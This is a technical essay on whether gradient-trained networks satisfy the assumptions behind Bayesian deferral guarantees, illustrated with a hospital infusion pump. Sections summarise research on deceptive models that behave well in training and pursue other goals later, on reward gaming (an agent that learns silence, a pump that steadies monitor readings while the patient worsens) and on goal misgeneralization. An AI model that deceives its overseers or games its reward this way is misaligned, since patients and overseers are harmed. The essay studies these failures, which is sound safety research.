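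This argument doesn't prove that SGD must fail. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, because each gradient reflects its own label until averaging hides that information. They expected gradient training to learn parity from a carefully designed starting point, chosen without knowledge of the subset. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), they proved that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from samples, if the initial weights are set up so that the updates carry out such an algorithm. The pump's network starts from ordinary random weights, so this result doesn't help the hospital.

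Gradient training has similar trouble with other targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report the same kind of bound for targets that apply a periodic function to an unknown weighted sum of the inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) applies the approach to collections of functions whose values at different inputs are almost independent when the function is drawn at random.

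A patient's physiology is unlikely to involve a parity of 15 readings. A parity of two is more plausible, as when a dose is dangerous if exactly one of two other drugs is present. There are only 190 pairs among 20 readings, so the bound allows a signal of up to $1/14$ of $G$. For a parity of three, it allows up to $1/34$. Signals of these sizes are large enough for gradient training to use, although the bound doesn't ensure that training succeeds.

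More informative records can also help. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example was a set of images of sloping lines, and the label was the parity of their slopes. As the number of images grew, training on the final label alone made no progress in 20,000 steps. Training that also used the slope of each line was much faster and was run for only 2,500 steps. The hospital could similarly record why the clinician chose a dose, such as a suspected sensor fault, and train the network to predict the reason too.

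### Accuracy at every input

The repaired Bayesian proof requires a model whose probabilities are close to the true ones in every situation. Safety proofs usually require this kind of accuracy, which takes far more data to reach than a small average error.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, assume that the target is itself a ReLU network of known size, so realizability holds exactly. Let the network have $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of width up to $3d$, and no weight larger than $c$. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, any learning algorithm needs at least

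$$2^d\, c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. With 15 inputs, seven layers and $c$ = 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof uses the same idea as the eluder-dimension bound for a single ReLU unit. The class contains networks that output zero everywhere except for a spike inside one small box. If there are more boxes than samples, some box contains no sample, and if all the sampled outputs are zero, the data don't determine whether that box contains a spike.

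The problem remains whether we choose the samples cleverly or at random. If we split the range of each of the pump's 20 readings in half, we get about a million boxes, and 50,000 records can fall in at most 5 percent of them.

The limit on the weights keeps narrow spikes low, so the bound depends strongly on the required accuracy. For a pump network with 20 inputs, three layers, about 5,000 parameters and no weight above 1, the general formula requires 24 samples for an error of 0.1 but 2.4 × 10²¹ for an error of 0.01.

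Grohs and Voigtlaender proved an asymptotic form of this result in 2021, for functions that networks can approximate increasingly well as they grow. They used the term "theory-to-practice gap" for the difference between what networks can approximate and what algorithms can learn from samples. If a network's approximation error is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, quadrupling the number of parameters halves the error. But under the bound by Berner and colleagues, the error a learner can guarantee from $m$ samples of a function with $d$ inputs falls no faster than $m^{-1/d}$, so with 20 inputs, halving it takes about a million times as many samples.

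They also trained networks to imitate other networks with one or three inputs, in 8,640 runs, and the largest errors were clearly higher than the average errors. In a separate illustration with a rapidly oscillating curve and 1,000 samples, the largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times the average of 0.0028.

These bounds concern the worst network in the class, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether they also hold for typical networks. A learner can avoid the bounds by using knowledge about the target. For example, a modest number of samples determines a polynomial of known degree in one variable. To use such knowledge, the hospital would need medical grounds for ruling out narrow spikes in the patients' responses.

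The bounds also apply to every learner, including an ideal Bayesian one, so they don't reflect a weakness specific to gradient training. However, a Bayesian learner could keep some probability on the spikes it hasn't ruled out and query the clinician about an unexplored box, whereas a single trained network gives one answer there with no indication that a spike is possible.

### Which of the fitting networks training prefers

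When many parameter settings fit the training data, the training procedure determines which one is reached. This effect, called implicit bias, is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) studied data that a straight boundary can divide without error. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights $w$ grow without bound, while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example.

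Once the classifier gets every example right, an example with label $y_i = \pm1$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-y_i w\cdot x_i}$. If this exponent is −10 for one example and −20 for another, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. The examples nearest the boundary therefore determine how it changes, and further training pushes it away from them. The boundary approaches the one with the largest margin slowly, with the difference shrinking only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ training steps. For multilayer ReLU networks the known results are weaker, and training may converge to a boundary that doesn't have the largest margin.

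Suppose the clinician stopped the drug at every recorded blood pressure up to 60 and continued it at every one from 70 upwards. The bias of gradient training will lead a linear classifier trained for long enough to put the boundary at 65, even if her real threshold is 61 or 69.

Multilayer networks tend to learn smooth patterns first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that they fit slow waves in the target before fast ones. The two similar patients show why, since a fast wave assigns different outputs to similar inputs, and those differences correspond to small eigenvalues of $K$. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets with both simple and complex predictive features. Their networks could rely on the simplest feature alone, even when a more complex one predicted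 better. A pump network might similarly rely on a monitor's alarm and ignore the pattern of readings that precedes a collapse.

More recently, *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the corresponding bias in transformers. Randomly changing small parts of the input changed the outputs of transformers less than those of other architectures, in both vision and language tasks. Parity is the opposite extreme, because changing any relevant reading reverses the answer. Low sensitivity makes the network robust to a noisy sensor, but it is a disadvantage when one abnormal potassium value should change the dose.

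In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an idealized learner that picks a transformer with a low complexity penalty from those that fit every input up to some length. They proved that if the target has a suitably simple description that works at every length, this learner eventually handles longer inputs correctly too. As the theory predicted, transformers trained on short strings could copy longer strings in which no symbol repeated, but they failed on longer strings at parity and at copying with repeated symbols.

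If the pump's network trains on stays of up to three days, this theory gives some reason to hope that in longer stays it will still apply rules such as "has this patient ever reacted badly to the drug?", but not that it will track five drugs through repeated rearrangements of the channels. The proof covers the idealized learner, and whether gradient training resembles that learner closely enough is still an empirical question.

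A preference for simplicity is a problem for the pessimistic agent in particular, because its safety proof depends on the disaster twin's weight. The twin never fits the data better than the true model, and it is more complicated because it must also detect the event $E$. A procedure that returns one simple network that fits the data will therefore not return the twin.

### Whether training samples from a posterior

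Premise 4 would be much stronger if training drew networks from a Bayesian posterior, a hypothesis that *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls probably false for real networks. Mingard and colleagues found evidence for an approximate version. They compared two probabilities for a function $f$ and a training set $S$:

- $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, the probability that SGD ends at a network computing $f$;
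- $P_B(f \mid S)$, the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it fits $S$.

The two were strongly correlated, and $P_B$ was much higher for simple functions with low error. The researchers conclude that networks generalize mainly because simple functions occupy far more of the space of weights than complicated ones, and that SGD's own biases matter less. Batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimizer had smaller effects.

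Those smaller differences may not matter for predicting average performance, but a deferral guarantee depends on hypotheses with very small posterior weights, such as 10⁻⁸, the weight at which the imitator drops a policy. Checking directly that SGD reaches a function with that weight as often as it should would take roughly a hundred million training runs.

Parity is a clear counterexample to any general claim that gradient training reaches the near-correct model. With 30 readings as input, the network in the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has 300 hidden units and 9,601 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a uniform prior gives each setting of the parameters a weight of $2^{-153{,}616}$. By the mixture inequality, a Bayesian learner's total loss is at most 153,616 ln 2 nats. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2 nats per example, so the Bayesian learner must begin to beat chance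 within 153,616 examples. Gradient training of the same network made no visible progress.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker make a more limited version of the claim in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are harder to reach than others. Under reasonable settings, they find that the local steady state, if there is one, is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. This result describes how training spreads probability around the point it has reached, so a good model elsewhere in weight space could have high posterior probability and still never be found.

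### The exchange between Hubinger and Kosoy

In 2021, AI safety researchers debated how much this matters for deferral guarantees. Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post about Cohen and colleagues' imitator, Evan Hubinger objected to analyses that assume a large population of models, one of which is accurate. He expected developers to use local search such as SGD no matter how much computing power they had, because it is much more efficient than Bayesian inference.

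Kosoy replied that there is no sharp division between the two. She expects any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs few samples relative to some sufficiently rich prior. She acknowledged that it is hard to prove this for a given algorithm and to add confidence thresholds that lead to a safety guarantee.

Hubinger accepted that SGD must be approximately Bayesian at some level but doubted that the useful error bounds would follow. He was most concerned about deceptive models, which behave well in training to pursue some other goal later. He wrote that it is "cold comfort" that a correct model exists if a deceptive one is easier to find and the search doesn't find the correct one.

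He illustrated this with two models that plan equally well but have different objectives. The models differ in complexity by roughly as much as their objectives do, and he expected the objective people want to be much more complicated. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit of complexity, a ten-bit difference gives the simpler, deceptive model about a thousand times the weight of the correct one. If both predict the training data equally well, no amount of that data changes the ratio, and a learner that returns only the most probable model returns the deceptive one.

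This argument shows that positive prior weight on the truth is not enough for a learner that keeps one model. In the same discussion, Cohen contrasted such a learner with a full Bayesian mixture, whose total loss grows only with $\ln(1/w)$ when the truth has prior weight $w$. If the learner follows only the most probable model, the bound grows with $1/w$. With $w$ = 10⁻⁶, the mixture loses about 14 nats in total, while the single-model learner could make up to a million wrong predictions, one for nearly every decision in the pump's lifetime. He considered this worst case unrealistic because most of the wrong models would fail on early observations.

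Keeping many models doesn't make the ratio of weights irrelevant either. Kosoy sketched a learner for a mentor who always chooses the same one of two actions in the same situation. If harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the truth has at least $\delta$, her learner asks roughly

$$\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

questions. A ten-bit advantage for the harmful hypotheses makes the second term about a thousand, which the clinician could manage. A hundred-bit advantage makes it about 10³⁰. One commenter gave significant probability to a ratio that large, while Kosoy was more optimistic that a good choice of prior would keep it small.

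Kosoy's other argument was about what realizability means. She had suggested training a network on synthetic environments drawn from a prior so that it would learn when to abstain. Hubinger objected that a capable model could tell training from deployment. Kosoy answered that it couldn't under her Bayesian definition, which treats the real environment as another draw from the same prior. If he rejected that, she said, the problem was the realizability assumption, not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. Hubinger agreed that this was the problem under her definition, but seriously questioned whether the assumption could apply in practice.

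By the end, Kosoy and Hubinger disagreed less than the opening comments suggest. Realizability under Kosoy's stronger definition rules out the case that worries Hubinger, but a network's capacity is no evidence that it meets that definition. Capacity shows at most that the class contains a good model, and Hubinger's objection to that weaker version of realizability stands.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms* (2024) supports Kosoy's view by proving that if an algorithm is nearly optimal on average over some unknown distribution of tasks, one can use it to recover the Bayesian posterior for that distribution. The method builds a martingale posterior. One trains the algorithm, draws an imaginary next observation from its predictions, adds it to the data and repeats. The variation among the models produced by many such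 sequences represents the uncertainty. However, an algorithm that is nearly optimal on average can still fail on a rare task.

The parity results support Hubinger's view, because they show that search can miss a truth that Bayesian inference would find. His prediction about deceptive models is harder to assess. In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. The experiments on simplicity bias compared image features and rules for strings of symbols, so they don't establish which of two goals is simpler for a network to represent.

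### A test with a known answer

If the pump's network predicts badly, the hospital can test whether training is the cause by training on data generated by another network, as Berner and colleagues did. The hospital uses one network as an artificial clinician, records its doses for 50,000 realistic patient histories, and trains a second network of the same architecture on these records. The model class then contains the exact function that produced the doses, so a large disagreement between the two networks can't be due to a lack of capacity.

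The hospital should search for the inputs where the two networks disagree most, since a random sample would mainly measure the average error. It should also give the artificial clinician features that are hard to learn, such as sharp thresholds, drug interactions, and exceptions for rare patients. If the second network misses an exception that the hospital deliberately included, the hospital has little reason to trust the same training procedure to find a real one. Success is weaker evidence, because the real clinician's policy may be harder to learn than the artificial one.

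## Checking whether the data decide between the models that fit

Suppose the pump's network could learn either of two dosing rules. Rule A sets the rate from the patient's weight and blood pressure. Rule B does the same but halves the rate when the blood contains too much creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The clinician follows rule B. None of the patients in the hospital's 50,000 records had failing kidneys, so both rules reproduce every recorded dose.

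A Bayesian learner that initially assigns 70 percent probability to rule A and 30 percent to rule B therefore still assigns the same probabilities after 50,000 records, or after 50 million from similar patients.

### What a learner does with a gap in its data

Suppose the imitator has both rules in its top set when the first patient with failing kidneys arrives. Rule A gives the full rate with probability one, and rule B gives half of it with probability one. The lowest probability that the two rules assign to either action is zero, so the imitator asks the clinician. The clinician halves the rate, and rule A's weight drops to zero. A KWIK learner with the same two rules would also ask once and delete rule A. One question is enough to fill the gap in the records, as the theorems are meant to ensure.

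A single network follows only one of the two rules. Rule A is simpler, so gradient training may well produce it, and the network then gives the full dose without asking. If each patient spends a day on the pump, a million decisions cover about 3,500 patients. If one in a hundred has failing kidneys, the network makes about 10,000 wrong decisions. Ten networks that have all learned rule A would make the same wrong decisions.

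Even an exact Bayesian learner can make this mistake if its threshold is too high. If $\alpha$ = 0.05 and rule B has a prior weight of 4 percent, the imitator's top set excludes rule B from the start, even though no record has provided evidence against it.

### Networks that pass the same test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data, such as the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions in one set of skin-cancer images. A classifier relied on that ink, as the most accurate predictor for those images must. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound predictor scores as well as the others, but nothing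 in training favors it.

This can happen even when realizability holds exactly. In a standard epidemic model, each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$, which is 0.1 per day both for $\beta$ = 0.2, $D$ = 10 and for $\beta$ = 0.6, $D$ = 2. But at the peak, about 15 percent of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from this model and fitted the same model to the early counts. The forecast depended on the initial value of $D$ in training.

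To look for the problem in deep networks, they trained the same network repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the distorted ones.

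Pre-training on a much larger image collection helped only partly. A larger network trained this way had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on pixelated images but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, where ResNet-50 had 0.8.

The medical examples are more like the pump example. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning and take extra samples from patients who need closer monitoring. A network can therefore predict risk partly from when a test was taken, but this may not work in a hospital with different routines.

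Overparameterization contributes to the problem. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a learning problem with more parameters than data points is inherently underspecified. In a simplified model of a very wide network, they could choose a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another that had the same test error before the shift.

These experiments used networks from 2020 or earlier, so the hospital can't learn from their numbers how large the effect is in a current model. It can run the same procedure on its own network.

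### Agents that learn a different goal

Training data can also leave an agent's goal undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards them only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned rewards.

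Training on more levels of the same kind can't determine which goal is right. *CoinRun* (2023) describes training on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million timesteps, but "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level with the coin at the end. Adding a few levels of a different kind can help much more. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

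Deciding between the models can take more varied data than this. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first put a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at varying spots within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

The part of the CoinRun agent's network that estimates future reward gave a high value to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. If the agent had been set to ask for help whenever this estimate was low, it would not have asked at the end of a level without a coin.

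These agents, too, are small by current standards. The experiments show that a competent agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not how often a modern system would do so.

### What a careful mentor leaves out

A more careful mentor is safer to imitate, but her records contain less about dangerous situations because she avoids them. Suppose one clinician's patients have a dangerous fall in blood pressure once in 10,000 decisions. On average, 50,000 of her records contain five such falls. If another clinician's patients have these falls a tenth as often, there is a 61 percent chance that 50,000 of her records contain none.

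More of her records would hardly help predict the effects of doses she never gives. A world-model in which triple the usual rate is harmless and one in which it is fatal can predict every recorded outcome equally well. Some planning methods guard against model errors by assuming that the model is approximately right everywhere. Cohen and Hutter object that obtaining such a model would require observing every failure state the method is supposed to avoid. Their pessimistic agent does not need those observations, as long as the fatal model stays in its top set.

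An imitator has to predict how the clinician would act in any state it reaches, but it doesn't need her reasons for avoiding an overdose. If a network that never queries her makes one error per 1,000 decisions, it makes at least one error on about a quarter of patient-days. An error can put a patient in a condition she would have prevented, and her records may not show how she would treat it. An imitator that queries her can fill this gap, because it gets her answers in the states its own actions produce.

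### A Bayesian predictor in a new situation

Keeping many hypotheses helps only if the agent asks for help when they disagree. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a KL-divergence penalty for departing from a base model that predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that when the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, the penalty may do little to restrain the agent in a new situation.

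Their proof uses a construction similar to the disaster twin. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a patient with failing kidneys. The predictor considers every computable model of the trusted person. For each model $\nu$, the class also contains a second model that copies $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second model's program is longer by at most

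$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

bits, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, $U$ is the reward function, $v$ is the reward level the policy must exceed, $\xi(h)$ is the predictor's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a constant. As with the twin, data from before $E$ can't change the ratio of the two models' weights.

After $E$, the predictor therefore assigns at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to the high-reward policies. An agent can follow such a policy using at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats in total, which is 69 nats if $\Delta$ is 100. Even a limit of 0.001 nats per decision allows 1,000 nats over a million decisions, so the agent could switch to the high-reward policy even if the clinician would never act that way. For example, a pump rewarded for steady readings might keep the monitor's numbers steady while the patient got worse.

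More training data barely improve this bound. They can improve it only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model from Mistral. An agent played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over the conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because after a few empty replies the base model itself was more likely to produce more.

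An agent that always does something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations diverges from the base model by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent with the smaller budget moved further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. Another language model rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian predictor and the simplicity of silence didn't come from its high reward.

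The predictor is right to be uncertain about new situations. Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the asking imitator instead. As long as the true policy is in the imitator's top set, any limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the clinician. The agent asks when it can't act within the limit. They could not test this proposal because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator well for a large model.

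### When good coverage is not enough

One might hope that realizability and good coverage together would be enough to learn from fixed records. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that they are not. They measure coverage by concentrability, the largest value of

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of the records with state $s$ and action $a$, and $\nu(s,a)$ is the probability of that pair at some step under some policy. If the ratio never exceeds 16, the records contain every reachable situation at no less than a sixteenth of the frequency with which any policy could produce it.

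In the example, the class has only two value functions, one of which is exactly right, and the ratio is at most 16. It is like a choice between two drugs. An established drug is worth 3/8 of the maximum reward. A new drug puts the patient into one of a huge number of conditions, from which some patients recover. The records also include conditions that the new drug never causes, but these are not marked.

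| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the conditions that the new drug can cause | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery from one of those conditions | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a third outcome from the other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recoveries among all recorded conditions | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes among all recorded conditions | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better drug | Established | New |

Each record shows a single step, either from the drug to a condition or from a condition to an outcome. With so many conditions, hardly any appears in two records, so the learner can't connect the steps, and both worlds produce records that look the same. With $S$ states, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records to choose well. If a patient has 20 readings with ten possible levels each, there are 10²⁰ states, and $S^{1/3}$ is about 4.6 million.

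The hospital could avoid this problem by keeping records of whole treatments, which would let it follow the patients who took the new drug. It could also ask a clinician who knows which drug is better. One answer would be enough to choose between the two value functions, because they differ on the first choice.

Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which every recorded state is reachable. Stronger assumptions, such as completeness, restore efficient learning. Completeness requires that a one-step planning update of any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break this condition, so a larger network class can satisfy realizability but lose completeness.

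### Measuring coverage

An auditor should start by counting patients. With a decision every five minutes and one day per patient, 50,000 records come from only about 174 people. If one patient in a hundred has failing kidneys, there is a 17 percent chance that the records include none. If the records do include none, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1.7 percent of similar patients have failing kidneys, which would still allow about 60 such patients over the pump's lifetime.

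The auditor should then count the records for each combination of condition and action, since a hundred records of patients with low blood pressure provide little evidence about the effect of raising the dose if the clinician always lowered it. The auditor can estimate the concentrability ratio by comparing these counts with the patients expected in service. If patients with failing kidneys make up 1 percent of future decisions but 0.01 percent of the records, the ratio is at least 100. If a combination will occur in service but never appears in the records, the ratio is infinite.

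Counting becomes impractical when each patient has many readings, because almost every patient is then unique. The auditor could instead use distance, as Plaut and colleagues do, measuring how far each new patient is from the nearest recorded patient who received the proposed dose. The distance measure must include creatinine, or patients with failing kidneys will appear well covered.

The auditor can also test the trained networks directly:

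1. Train the network with several random seeds and check that the copies do equally well on ordinary test records.
2. Take recorded patients, change one reading at a time, such as creatinine, and compare the doses the copies propose.
3. Train another copy to fit the records equally well while giving a different dose to the altered patients.

The third step matters because copies trained the same way may all have learned rule A. If the auditor can build a network that follows rule B and fits the records just as well, the data aren't enough to choose between the two rules.

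The result might be poor in one of two ways. Ten copies of the network might agree to within 1 percent on test patients but differ twofold when creatinine is high, or a rival model might halve the dose and be just as accurate. The hospital should then collect the clinician's decisions for patients with high creatinine, including her answers to simulated cases. Until it has them, it should use a fixed rule outside the network to refer every patient with creatinine above the recorded range to the clinician.

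## Checking whether the ensemble or approximate posterior keeps the right alternatives

If a Bayesian agent's posterior contains both rule A, which ignores creatinine, and rule B, which halves the rate when creatinine is high, the agent asks the clinician about the first patient with failing kidneys. The pump's network has no posterior, so the hospital has to approximate one. The agent will ask only if that approximation contains something like rule B.

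### How the approximations work

An exact posterior would give a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, and nobody can compute that for a large network. Engineers use several substitutes:

| Method | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Train several networks on the same records from different random starting weights | Everything except the few settings where training ended |
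| Monte Carlo dropout | Train one network, then switch off random units each time it predicts | Settings unlike the trained one |
| Laplace approximation | Train one network, then fit a bell curve to the posterior around its weights | Settings outside that bell curve |
| Variational inference | Choose a simple family of distributions, usually bell curves, and adjust it to match the posterior | Other, separate regions of good settings |
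| Sampling | Wander through the settings, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability | In theory nothing, in practice whatever the run doesn't reach |

Dropout, Laplace and variational methods usually describe the neighbourhood of one good setting. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) calls this a crude approximation, because networks are known to have many separate regions of good settings. A deep ensemble can reach several regions but represents each by a single point. Its memory use also grows with the number of members, and *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) points out that this limits its use where memory is scarce.

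If the members of an ensemble were independent samples from the true posterior, even a small ensemble would probably include rule B. If rule B has a posterior weight of 30 percent, five samples have an 83 percent chance of including it at least once, and ten samples have a 97 percent chance. But training may not produce networks in proportion to their posterior weights.

### How the starting weights affect disagreement

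Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, calculates the disagreement exactly for linear models, which predict a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$. Suppose each member has more weights than there are records and starts from random weights with standard deviation $s$. Gradient training moves the weights only in directions in which the records provide information. In every other direction, each member keeps its random starting weights. Once the members fit the records exactly, the variance of their predictions for a new patient $x$ is

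$$s^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2, \qquad P_N = I - X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}X$$

where the rows of $X$ are the recorded inputs. The matrix $P_N$ removes from $x$ everything that resembles the records and keeps the rest. For a Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a standard deviation of $\tau$, the posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$ if the records contain no noise.

For example, suppose we describe each patient by two numbers, the deviations of blood pressure and creatinine from normal. Every recorded patient had normal creatinine, so all the records lie along the first axis, and the single record (1, 0) can stand for them all. Then

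$$P_N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a new patient (1, 2), $P_N x$ is (0, 2), which has a squared length of 4. With $s$ = 0.1, the ensemble's variance is 0.04. With $\tau$ = 1, the Bayesian variance is 4, which is 100 times as large. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 2. An agent that asks the clinician whenever the standard deviation exceeds 0.5 would ask about this patient if it used the Bayesian value, but not if it used the ensemble's.

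A gap can also exist when every input varies. Suppose the two numbers are blood pressure and heart rate, and in the records they always rise and fall together, along the direction (1, 1). The records then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. A new patient's readings of (2, 0) are the sum of (1, 1), which the records cover, and (1, −1), which they don't.

Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 data points. The formula's typical error was 1.9 percent across starting scales spanning two and a half powers of ten. The ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian variance only when $s$ equaled $\tau$.

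In this linear case, the ensemble understates the variance by the same factor for every patient, so it still ranks patients correctly by uncertainty. The hospital could multiply the variance by 100 if it knew $\tau$. But $\tau$ describes how strongly the dose might depend on creatinine, and the hospital can't estimate that from records in which creatinine was always normal, so it would have to choose $\tau$ on medical grounds.

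Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all the weights during training, makes the problem worse. The fit to the records doesn't depend on the weight on creatinine, so only the penalty changes that weight, and after enough training it is close to zero in every member. Creatinine then has almost no effect on any member's predictions, and the predictions agree as if every member had learned rule A.

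### Whether larger networks disagree less

Kosoy suggested to Hubinger that running SGD from random starting points might yield something like the several most probable models. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process probably behave very similarly, and will likely become more similar as networks grow.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved something close to this for random-feature models, in which the hidden units keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. That layer starts at zero, so the members differ only in their hidden units. If each member has more hidden units than there are records, the average of infinitely many members makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the average squared difference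 between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the network were larger.

When the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance among members with $D$ hidden units and $N$ records is

$$\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}\; r^2(x)$$

where $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the size of the infinitely wide solution and $r^2(x)$ is a Bayesian posterior variance. With 50,000 records, going from 100,000 hidden units to a million cuts the disagreement by a factor of 19. The Bayesian variance stays the same, because the larger networks have no more information about patients with failing kidneys. So the remedy that the capacity argument recommends, a larger network, can make an ensemble more confident without good reason.

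Under the Gaussian formula, the ensemble variance at least ranks patients in the same order as the Bayesian variance. With more realistic features, the ratio between the two variances changes from input to input. When Dern and colleagues trained ReLU models with 200 hidden units on six data points, the two variances had clearly different shapes, so no single factor could have corrected the ensemble variance. These models also leave out the learning that happens in hidden units in practice. But as in these models, an ensemble of ordinary neural networks trained on 12,000 housing records predicted about as well as a single network with the same total number of parameters.

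*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that networks can differ in their weights without differing in their predictions. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, two units can replace one and split its contribution 30 to 70 or 50 to 50 without changing any prediction. If the network has more units than necessary, the posterior spreads over all such splits even with unlimited data, though every network in it computes the same function. Rügamer confirmed this with networks of 5 to 40 hidden units, trained on up to 16,384 data points generated by a network with five units. The hospital should therefore compare the doses its networks output and ignore differences in their weights.

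Rügamer also found that a deep ensemble exactly matches the posterior when the network has just enough units to represent the true function and the data are unlimited. The members then differ only in the order of their units, so they all compute the same function. The result also assumes that the data determine the function everywhere, which rules out gaps like the one in the hospital's records.

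### The case for ensembles

The most favourable evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), which compares ensembles with a bootstrap that trains many networks, each on a different random reweighting of the training examples. The paper proves that, with enough data, the variation among the bootstrapped networks gives the correct Bayesian uncertainty if the model class contains the truth and the data determine its parameters.

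They then split the bootstrap uncertainty into a part from the reweighting and a part from the random seeds. On four datasets, two of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles, the reweighting contributed only 21 to 55 percent as much as the seeds. The uncertainty from ordinary ensembles, which vary only the seeds, was 83 to 94 percent of the seed part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the ensembles captured between 54 and 78 percent of the bootstrap total.

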